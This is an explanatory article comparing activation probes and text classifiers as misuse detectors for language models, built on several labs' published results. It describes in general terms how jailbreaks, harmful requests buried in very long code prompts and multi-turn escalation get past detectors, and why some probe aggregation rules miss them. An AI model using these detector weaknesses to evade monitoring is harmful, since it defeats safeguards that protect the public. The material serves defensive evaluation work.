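# When activation probes and output classifiers lose accuracy on different inputs

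## What do probes and output classifiers read, and what have production reports compared?

Companies that offer large language models to the public often run separate detectors to catch misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network or making a nerve agent. Training the model to refuse stops many of these requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. A detector adds a second check by scoring the conversation. If the score is high enough, the company can block the reply or send the conversation for closer review.

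A text classifier reads the user's input, the model's output, or both. An activation probe reads numbers that the model computes internally while processing that text. Probes appeal to developers because they take very little extra computation to run. Developers train or tune both kinds of detector on examples, and both tend to do worse on inputs unlike those examples, though not always on the same inputs. A company that runs both would therefore want to know how many of each one's misses the other catches.

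### Tokens, activations and the linear probe

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the lists for earlier tokens. A token's activation at a given layer is its list as it stands at that layer. Because each layer uses information from earlier tokens, the activation for the last word of a reply also carries information about the request.

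A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest version is the linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it in roughly this form, for a text $S$ with $n$ tokens whose activations are $x_1, \ldots, x_n$:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives a score for one token. It then averages the token scores. A constant $b$ shifts the result, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The detector flags the text when

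$$\sigma(f(S) + b) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The language model underneath stays as it was.

Averaging is one of several aggregation rules, which turn token scores into a score for the whole text. A probe can instead take the highest token score, or smooth the scores along the text and then take the highest. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The choice of rule matters a great deal on a prompt the length of several books, though it may matter little on a short one.

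A linear probe needs far less compute than a separate text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some twenty thousand times as many. However, a probe fits the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

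### Which text a text classifier receives

An output classifier evaluates only the model's reply, an exchange classifier evaluates the reply together with the conversation that led to it, and an input classifier evaluates the prompt before the model answers. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system, from 2025, paired an input classifier with an output classifier.

The difference between the first two matters when the prompt changes what words in the reply mean. For example, attackers found that they could get a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings. A detector that receives only the reply gets a text about food flavorings, with little in it to flag. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt in which the user set up the substitution. Anthropic's version scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the reply grows, a batch of tokens at a time.

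Developers separately choose how to build the classifier. They can train a fairly small language model further on labeled examples, which produces a fine-tuned classifier, or they can give a general-purpose model the text with an instruction to classify it as harmful or harmless. A prompted model has had no special training for the task, so there is no narrow training set that new inputs could differ from. But someone still has to write the instruction, and usually tests it on examples.

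Probes, too, can run on the prompt or on the reply, which complicates comparisons with text classifiers. If a probe on the reply beats an output classifier, the activations may hold information that the words do not show, or the probe may have benefited only from traces of the request in the activations. Comparing the probe with an exchange classifier removes most of this ambiguity, because both detectors then have access to the prompt and the reply. A probe on the prompt is most naturally compared with an input classifier.

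### Error rates, thresholds and distribution shift

Suppose a detector scores nine prompts. The four harmful ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags three of the four harmful prompts, so its miss rate (the share of harmful prompts it fails to flag) is 25%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, the one that scored 0.7, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) is 20%.

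Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine prompts form 20 harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

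Suppose users start pasting long documents around the same nine requests, and every score halves. This is a distribution shift: the new inputs differ systematically from the ones the developer used to train and tune the detector. The highest harmful score is now 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the miss rate rises to 100%. The false-positive rate drops to zero. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.85, and lowering the threshold to 0.275 restores the old performance exactly. If the long documents had scrambled the order, no threshold would have helped. A high miss rate can occur in both cases, so the choice of threshold matters to any comparison of detectors.

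Production systems have to run at false-positive rates far below 20%, because nearly all traffic is harmless and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Some research groups therefore measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve where false positives are rare.

### The Google DeepMind report

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for help with cyberattacks. Every detector in their study classifies inputs. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because a malicious request can look almost the same as one from a security engineer checking her own systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

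The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. The group tried linear probes, attention probes and several new designs. Two of the new designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Most of the designs pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. The group trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, which are examples set aside for tuning.

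The training set is small for the field. The paper's breakdown lists 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts unrelated to security, and 41 multi-turn attacks. The group also reports training on hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, but the breakdown doesn't list them. Only one probe, an attention probe, was trained on long inputs. The group trained it to find out what direct training would achieve, at 22 times the usual training cost.

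Nine test sets follow, each with its own error rate:

- Four contain harmless cases: ordinary short prompts, short hard negatives, multi-turn hard negatives, and very long coding prompts.
- Five contain attacks: short ones, very long ones, multi-turn ones, short attacks altered by known jailbreak methods, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro has rewritten as a story.

The long prompts are synthetic. The group surrounded short requests with entire code repositories, and the harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the harmful request sits at the very start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The group excluded 1,711 of its original 2,147 long attacks because they shared their core request with the training data, which left 436. The multi-turn attacks are also synthetic. They open with an innocent or ambiguous question and escalate over several turns.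 For the 431 rewritten attacks in the test set, another model checked the reply to make sure that the request was still harmful after rewriting.

The group used three prompted models as text classifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, all with the same fixed instruction. Each returns a verdict without a score, so these classifiers have no threshold to adjust. The group set the probes' threshold by minimizing a weighted error on short validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probes read Flash's activations, so when they are compared with the Flash classifier, neither detector has the advantage of a stronger underlying model.

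The paper also combines the two kinds of detector in a cascade. The probe, which takes less compute, classifies the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to a prompted Gemini model. A side study applies the same probe designs to a different model, Gemma 2 9B, using 12 public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news topics. Its training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it doesn't show how the probes perform under distribution shift.

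### Anthropic's two reports

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from January 2026, concerns requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe covers the whole exchange and produces a score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. For the main analysis, Cunningham and colleagues attached the probe to Claude Sonnet 4 and fed it the activations from all layers at once.

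Scoring every token complicates training because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and many harmful exchanges begin with harmless text. A naive method would penalize the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. The group averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens so that one stray token could not trigger an alarm. It also weighted the training error toward the places where the probe gave the highest harm scores, which removes most of the penalty for scoring the opening as harmless.

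Language models wrote the synthetic training exchanges to fit a "constitution", a written account of permitted and forbidden content. The probe's labels came from another text classifier, which the group had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe learned in part to reproduce a text classifier's scores. If this has any effect, it probably makes the two kinds of detector err more alike, though the group found that labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well.

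The group compared the probe with two fine-tuned exchange classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third of that size. They set every threshold so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison cleaner than Google DeepMind's, where the probes have adjustable thresholds and the prompted models do not. The test data consists of about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system tried to extract weapons information. None of those attackers had contributed exchanges to the training data. A detector gets credit if it flags an exchange at any point. The group cut the data off at 20,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how the detectors perform on prompts close to the length of Google DeepMind's.

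Anthropic's later system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses both detectors. A probe monitors all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned exchange classifier. The final decision uses an ensemble, a weighted combination of the two scores with slightly more weight on the probe. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system, but their results are for the combination and don't show what the probe or the classifier would have caught alone.

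*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic post (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers biological weapons and models of the Claude 3 Sonnet family. All its detectors read only prompts. The group left out replies because a prompt classifier receives the same text as the model it protects, which makes comparison with a probe straightforward, and because prompts account for the vast majority of the tokens such a system processes.

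The post tests three linear probes. One averages activations over the prompt. Another uses the same training but scores each token separately, smooths the scores and takes the highest. The third appends a question to the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the end of that question. The post also tests text classifiers. Four are fine-tuned models with running costs between 0.6% and 25% of the protected model's. The other two are the largest classifier in the family and a prompted version of the protected model. Finally, the post tests a hybrid that retrains only the last layer or last few layers of the large model and reuses everything below. Like a probe, the hybrid starts from activations, but it is much bigger.

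Training used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, many of which the group had rewritten using jailbreak templates, other languages or ciphers. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts come from a fixed set of dangerous questions, altered with a mix of familiar and new transformations. Another 2,500 come from people who had attacked a different Claude system without knowing anything about these probes. The group measured accuracy with a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and weighted toward the low end.

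In that second part, the group kept only attacks that had drawn a harmful reply, and it used an output classifier to decide which replies were harmful. An output classifier could hardly be tested fairly on those prompts, because the selection had already removed the cases it missed.

### OpenAI and Reflection AI

OpenAI published its probe work in a November 2026 post by Makelov and co-authors, *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the OpenAI probe's design with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The OpenAI probe passes each activation through a small neural network and then pools the tokens by attention, as Google DeepMind's attention probe does, but adds a decay term. Its training labels apply to single turns of a conversation. The comparison covers only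 architecture and labeling, not OpenAI's test data, the languages in that data or the text classifiers compared with the probe.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's internal system for monitoring its own AI agents. A model-based reviewer is layer 1, and automated investigation and human response are higher layers. The system targets misbehavior by the model itself rather than misuse by customers.

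A fourth comparison, by Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, covers long agent sessions in which a model plans, runs commands and reads the results. Their probe reads activations from Beam, the company's own model, and carries a running memory from token to token. They split each session into chunks, each covering one request or action, and had a language model label every chunk using a multi-step procedure. The training set has 52,387 conversations, and the test set has 6,282 with a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

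The text classifiers in that study are three prompted models, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each receives a completed chunk with the conversation before it and returns a score from 0 to 100. The group chose thresholds for all detectors on the same validation sessions, aiming to flag at most 1% or 5% of the harmless sessions. The group also built an attention probe similar to OpenAI's but trained it on the study's own chunk labels, so its scores are weak evidence of how well OpenAI's probe works.

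### Which shifts the comparisons cover

| | Kramár and colleagues | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | The 2025 Anthropic post | Alfano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse domain | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Text classifiers | Three prompted models, reading inputs | Two fine-tuned exchange classifiers | Fine-tuned models and one prompted model, reading inputs | Three prompted models, reading each chunk with its context |
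| Very long inputs | Separate results, at around 900,000 tokens | None (cut at 20,000 tokens) | No separate result | Results by session length |
| Multi-turn or agent sessions | Separate results for multi-turn conversations | No separate result | No separate result | Agent sessions in the main test, with a separate test on isolated requests |
| Languages other than English | No separate result | No separate result | In the training data, but no separate result | None in the main results |
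| Encoded or disguised requests | Separate results for jailbreaks and rewritten attacks | One pooled result for human attacks | One pooled result | Replay of recorded attacks |
| Domains of misuse absent from training | None | None | None | None |

Only two of the four reports give separate error rates for several shifts. Google DeepMind's gives them for long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, among others. Alfano and colleagues give them for harmless coding sessions, isolated requests and replayed attacks, all at thresholds fixed beforehand on validation data. The reports contain almost nothing on language. Google DeepMind describes its prompts by length, number of turns and kind of attack, but not by language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports one figure per detector for all its human attacks together. The 2025 post comes closest, since translation was one of the transformations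 in its training data, but it doesn't report separate results for translated prompts or ciphers. Evidence on languages has to come from other sources, mostly academic work on smaller models.

None of the four studies compares a probe with a classifier that reads only outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes an output classifier as half of the older Anthropic system, but compares it with an exchange classifier rather than a probe. Results from the other text classifiers do not necessarily apply to output classifiers. In the Google DeepMind tests with long prompts, for example, a prompted model that reads inputs has to find one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. An output classifier would read only the reply, which might be a page long, and could well do better than either detector in the study. If the reply were disguised, it would probably do worse than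 they would, because it would not see the request that explains the disguise.

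## Why do very long inputs defeat some probes and not others?

When a prompt surrounds one harmful request with 900,000 tokens of code, whether a probe catches the request can depend almost entirely on how it aggregates its token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained two linear probes in the same way. The one that averaged its token scores missed 99% of the long attacks, while the one that smoothed them and took the highest smoothed score missed 2%.

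### How an average hides a short request

Suppose a linear probe averages its token scores and flags any prompt whose average is above zero. A harmful request takes up 500 tokens that score +6 each, and every other token scores −1. With $m$ harmless tokens around the request, the mean is

$$\frac{500 \times 6 - m}{500 + m}$$

With 1,000 harmless tokens, the mean is about +1.3 and the probe flags the prompt. The mean falls to zero at 3,000 harmless tokens and is negative beyond that, reaching −0.996 at 900,000.

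Lowering the threshold would hardly help. A prompt of the same length with no harmful request would score −1, so the request moves the mean by only 0.004. The threshold would have to fall within that gap to separate the two prompts, and the average scores of real code repositories surely differ by more than 0.004.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For each token $j$ it computes a second number, $a_j$, that determines how much the token's score $s_j$ counts:

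$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}$$

The probe can have several such weightings, known as heads, and add up their results. In principle this solves the problem, since the probe can learn to give tokens in a harmful request more weight than tokens in ordinary code. But the weights have to be very uneven. If each harmful token in the example counts $k$ times as much as a harmless one, the score is positive only when $k > m/3{,}000$, which means $k > 300$ for $m = 900{,}000$ harmless tokens.

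Training on short prompts does little to make a probe learn weights like that. The short attacks in the Google DeepMind data have fewer than 10,000 tokens. If the example's request were in one of the longest of them, a $k$ of just over three would be enough. A probe could therefore do very well on short training data and still have weights that are too even for the long prompts by a factor of a hundred.

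The dilution also shows up in the way an attention probe runs. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't need to go back over the whole prompt at every token. It can keep a running average $A$ and update it:

$$A_n = A_{n-1} + \beta_n\,(s_n - A_{n-1}), \qquad \beta_n = \frac{e^{a_n}}{\sum_{i \le n} e^{a_i}}$$

The sum in the denominator of $\beta_n$ grows with every token. If all tokens have equal weight, the tenth token moves the average a tenth of the way toward its own score, and the 900,000th moves it 1/900,000 of the way. A harmful request at the end of a long prompt therefore barely changes the average. A request at the start changes it a lot, but the code that follows moves it back.

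### Rules that take a maximum

The alternative is to score the worst passage in the prompt and let the rest count for nothing. Anthropic did this in its 2025 post with an exponential moving average, a running score in which older tokens fade quickly:

$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j$$

This update is the same as the attention probe's, except that a constant $\alpha$ replaces the shrinking $\beta_n$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's work, the latest four tokens carry about 94% of the weight. In the example, the running score rises from −1 to above +5.9 within seven tokens of the start of the request, no matter how much code came before it.

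The decay term that Alfano and colleagues list for OpenAI's probe may have a related effect. If it steadily reduces the weight of older tokens, code far back in the input stops diluting a new request.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduce, does without smoothing. Each head $h$ has its own score for every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_j s_{h,j}$$

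Their other main design takes the maximum of rolling means. It slides a window of $w$ tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest. For one head:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{a_j}}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar{s}_t$$

The default window is ten tokens. In the example, any window entirely inside the harmful request scores +6, whether the rest of the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million.

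These rules respond differently to noise. Suppose one odd token in a harmless file scores +12 and every other token scores −1. A one-head MultiMax probe scores the prompt at 12, the exponential moving average at 5.5, and a ten-token window with equal weights at 0.3. Harmful requests usually run over many tokens, so a wider window removes many false alarms of this kind while detecting nearly as many attacks.

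### Why a maximum causes false alarms on long prompts

Every window is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 900,000 of them would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.9} \approx 0.59$$

A harmless prompt with 1,000 windows would have a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged. A developer who tuned the threshold on short prompts would find nothing wrong with it, but the same threshold would flag most very long harmless prompts. To lower the false-positive rate on those to 1%, the chance of a false positive per window would have to fall to about one in 90 million.

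Neighboring ten-token windows share nine tokens and tend to score alike, so 900,000 of them offer far fewer than 900,000 independent chances. If every ten windows counted as one, the 59% would drop to about 9%, but the risk would still rise with length. A mean doesn't have this problem because more harmless tokens only make it steadier.

Another weakness of MultiMax is that its heads can take their highest scores from different tokens. A harmless prompt can therefore get a high total from a suspicious word in one file and an unrelated suspicious word half a million tokens later. Adding heads makes more of these combinations possible.

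### What happened on the Google DeepMind prompts

The table compares the main results on the near-million-token prompts with results on short ones. Unless marked otherwise, the probes' training data and thresholds came from short prompts only.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
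| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, tested with a maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
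| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The two rules that average over the whole prompt fail on the long attacks, while the rules that take a maximum catch nearly all of them. However, the maximum rules generally raise more false alarms. The 20-head MultiMax probe misses no long attack but flags 82.14% of long harmless prompts, against 1.12% of short ones. It ranks last among the detectors because the group's overall score heavily penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic.

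Rolling attention avoids most of this. Averaging over ten tokens is apparently enough to remove the isolated spikes while keeping the request detectable. The group chose this probe for its further experiments. Its overall error was slightly lower with the MultiMax rule, but its results then varied much more between random starting points. That variation is also a reason for some caution about the worst MultiMax figures. The group picked starting points using short validation prompts, which don't show how a probe will behave on long ones.

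In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the ordinary attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed about seven in eight attacks, which is what dilution would produce. These results contradict their stated reason for introducing MultiMax, that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

Both AlphaEvolve probes in the study also take a maximum over tokens. The search started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at something like MultiMax, which no one had supplied. The final design uses the lowest value as well as the highest. However, it is a less clean test of whether short training data can be enough, because the probe learned its weights from short prompts but the search used error rates on some long prompts as feedback.

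Long prompts can defeat text classifiers too. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three prompted models, missed 55.41% of the long attacks and 11.37% of the short ones. Flash and Pro did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, possibly because the long attacks contain different underlying requests that were easier to recognize. Pro missed more than Flash in both sets, so its weaker result on long prompts is probably due more to how readily it calls a request malicious than to length.

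When a long attack opens with the harmful request, the request could leave a trace in the activations of all the code after it. If the linear probe could detect such a trace, its mean score should have stayed high on those prompts. It missed almost all of them, so any trace was either too faint for the probe or of a kind it had not learned to detect.

### How many attacks lie behind the percentages?

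The selected probe's 3.03% is half of Flash's 6.06%, but the small number of test cases makes this weak evidence that the probe is better.

The paper's table of sample sizes lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set. That must be the count before the group removed attacks that overlapped with the training data, since only 436 remained afterward. Neither number fits the published percentages. Out of 436 attacks, 13 misses would be 2.98% and 14 would be 3.21%, so 3.03% is impossible. Out of 1,718, no whole number of misses gives Flash's 6.06%.

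A test set of 231 cases fits the reported miss rates on long attacks. Seven misses out of 231 is 3.03%, 14 is 6.06%, 31 is Pro's 13.42%, 128 is Flash Lite's 55.41%, and 229 is the mean probe's 99.13%. Of the 16 detectors in the full results, 15 have a rate that matches a whole number of misses out of 231. The figure is inferred from rounded percentages, and Kramár and colleagues don't state it, but this many matches would be a strange coincidence if it were wrong.

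On that reading, the probe missed seven attacks and Flash missed 14. The standard 95% confidence intervals for their miss rates overlap, at about 1.5% to 6.1% for the probe and 3.6% to 9.9% for Flash. Both detectors classified the same prompts, so a list of which ones each missed would allow a sharper comparison, but the paper gives only the totals. The gap between the probe's seven misses and the mean probe's 229 is too large for uncertainty of this size to explain.

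The exception among the 16 is the attention probe with long training data. Its 1.34% miss rate does not correspond to a whole number out of 231, and its 1.17% false-positive rate does not correspond to a whole number out of the 812 long harmless prompts, though every other detector's does. This probe may have been tested on a different set, since according to the paper's list of contributions, one researcher ran all the final probe evaluations except those for the long-trained probe. Its miss rate would fit 23 out of the unfiltered 1,718, but it would also fit three out of 224. If the test used the unfiltered set, many of its requests would have appeared in the training data, and the result would look better than it should.

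The comparison with Flash also depends on the threshold. In an appendix, the group repeats the tests with misses counting one-fifth as much, which favors higher thresholds. The selected probe then misses 23 of the 231 long attacks (9.96%) and flags 0.37% of the long harmless prompts. Flash has no adjustable threshold, so it still misses 14 attacks and has a false-positive rate of about 0.7%. Neither detector is clearly better on long prompts, because the probe misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms than Flash in the main results, and the reverse is true in the appendix.

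The same appendix shows that the threshold caused much of the trouble with maximums. With a different threshold, the attention probe tested with a maximum flags 3.82% of long harmless prompts instead of 43.97%, and still misses only 2.16% of the attacks. The 20-head MultiMax probe's false-positive rate falls from 82.14% to 23.40%, which is still far too high to use. The mean probe misses every long attack.

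### Two ways to repair the failure

Two separate changes each cut the miss rate from around 90% or more to a few percent. The first uses a different aggregation rule and still trains on short prompts. The second keeps the attention probe's rule and adds long prompts to its training data.

The clearest evidence for the first repair comes from the linear probes. The mean and moving-average versions are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. Switching from the mean to the moving average cuts the miss rate from 99.13% to 1.73%. Since the probe was trained on short prompts, the activations around the harmful request must still look much as they do in a short prompt, even with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code nearby. The mean probe also computes useful scores for those tokens, but their effect is lost when it averages them with the scores for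 the rest of the input.

The second repair shows that averaging over the whole prompt can also work. After training on long examples, the attention probe missed 1.34% of the attacks and flagged 1.17% of the harmless prompts. Presumably it learned the kind of very uneven weights that the example requires, though Kramár and colleagues don't report the weights. Fixing either the unsuitable rule or the lack of long training examples was therefore enough to correct the original failure.

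A probe's failure on long inputs therefore doesn't show that the activations lack the needed information. A company that had tested only the mean probe might have decided that activations stop carrying information about a request in a long prompt, and that it needed a text classifier for such cases. Testing the moving-average probe on the same model's activations would have corrected this mistake. On this kind of input, two probes can differ from each other far more than a good probe differs from a good text classifier.

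The two repairs require very different amounts of resources. The 22-fold increase from training on long inputs comes mainly from the amount of data. A model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation would produce about eight gigabytes of activations from a single layer for a prompt of one million tokens. The full set did not fit in the memory of the group's processors, so they had to build a system that moved data in and out during training. They also had to use smaller batches and mix short and long prompts so that neither kind dominated a stretch of training.

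A developer who trains one probe might accept the extra computation needed to train on long inputs, but it is harder to accept when training each design from 100 starting points or searching through thousands of designs. Changing the rule adds almost no computation to training, and AlphaEvolve's final design came close to the probe trained on long inputs on the group's overall error measure, at 2.53% against 2.38%. The drawback is false alarms, which the developer has to control with smoothing and a suitable threshold.

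### False alarms in very long coding sessions

The long prompts in the Google DeepMind study are artificial, and the false-alarm problem might differ in real work. Alfano and colleagues ran their detectors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. Their probe checks every token, so it has about a million chances to raise a false alarm in the longest session.

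It flagged 18 of the sessions (0.56%) at the threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. An attention probe flagged 1.62%, and a probe with no memory that scored each token with a small neural network flagged 0.65%. At the stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1%, all three flagged less than 0.1%. Their false-positive rates were far lower than those of the MultiMax probes.

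Two differences in method probably help. First, the group trained on long sessions, with a median of about 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. The training error gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a single suspicious-looking token in harmless text increased it heavily. Second, the group set the threshold by counting flagged sessions rather than flagged tokens or passages. If longer sessions gave a probe more chances to make a mistake, the validation data already reflected that, at least up to the lengths it contained.

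The SWE-chat sessions were also easier than the validation set, which included harmless security work that resembles an attack. SWE-chat is mostly ordinary programming. That is probably why the observed rates fell so far below the 5% target, and it means the result can't show that length alone has no effect. In sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, the group's own probe flagged fewer sessions than the other two, but the confidence intervals are wide.

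The prompted text classifiers did better still. At the looser setting, GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of the sessions, Kimi K3 flagged one and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged three. Their task was easier in one respect, because each judged a whole session at once, with a threshold set for whole sessions. When a session was too long for a model to read in a single pass, the group split it into parts and used the highest score. Taking the maximum over a few parts adds far fewer chances for a false alarm than taking it over a million tokens.

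The test includes no attacks from SWE-chat, so the low false-positive rates there don't measure missed attacks. The group could measure both false positives and misses in its synthetic agent sessions, where probes and text classifiers both became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer.

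## What happens when harm builds up over a conversation or an agent session?

An attacker can split a harmful request across a conversation so that no single passage contains all of it. A probe that scores short passages and takes the highest score can then miss the request, although the same method can find a complete request surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes several ways an attacker can build up harm over a conversation. The attacker can ask separately about chemical ingredients, synthesis conditions and purification steps. They can also start on a harmless topic and drift toward a harmful one over 6 to 34 turns, or hold an ordinary discussion and then ask the model to rewrite everything above as a step-by-step guide.

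### Why a maximum or an average can miss the pattern

Take a service on which one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. An attacker asks five questions, each of them five times as common in attacks as in legitimate conversations. If the questions are otherwise independent, the odds that the conversation is an attack after $k$ of them are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 5^k$$

The first question raises the probability of an attack to 0.5%, and the fifth raises it to 76%. But a detector that scores each question by itself gives all five the same low score, so their maximum and mean are just as low. To catch this attack, a detector has to add up the evidence from all five questions. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the detector would then flag every legitimate user who asked even one such question.

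A probe that scores one token at a time is somewhat less limited, because the activations for the fifth question also carry information about the first four. If those activations represent where the conversation is heading, the probe may be able to detect it. But the probe has to learn to recognize such activations, and a training set of short, explicit attacks contains few examples of them.

A detector that receives only the latest reply can miss the harm when an attacker splits up the questions, because each reply supplies only one piece. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defense against multi-turn attacks, notes that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation. An output classifier is more likely to catch the harm when the attacker asks for a rewritten guide, because the reply puts all the harmful content in one place, even though the final prompt looks innocent by itself. *Does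 the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes from a review of such attacks that a detector needs the dialogue history.

### Escalating conversations in the Google DeepMind tests

Every detector that Kramár and colleagues tested had access to the earlier turns. The table compares the results on multi-turn conversations with those on short attacks. The harmless conversations here are hard negatives because they discuss security and develop over several turns but never become malicious.

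| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 27.41% | 14.75% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Rolling attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.12% | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
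| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 5.41% | 75.41% |

The selected probe and Flash both miss 8.58% of short attacks. On multi-turn attacks, the probe's miss rate triples, while Flash's rises by a little more than half. This is the study's clearest example of two detectors that perform equally well on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones.

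Switching the linear probe from a mean to a moving average worked well for long prompts but fails here. It cuts the miss rate from 63.32% to 5.41%, but the probe then flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The probe's token scores probably reflect how much a passage sounds like an attack, and legitimate discussions of security also contain such passages. Training the attention probe on long inputs helps only a little, cutting its miss rate from 35.91% to 29.34%.

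These percentages come from a small number of conversations. The paper lists 320 multi-turn attacks in the test set, but the published miss rates all match whole numbers out of 259, and the false-positive rates all match whole numbers out of 61. If those are the true totals, Flash missed 35 attacks and the selected probe missed 68. The 95% confidence intervals are about 10% to 18% for Flash and 21% to 32% for the probe, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The false-positive rates are much less certain, because Flash wrongly flagged only 12 of the 61 conversations and the probe only seven.

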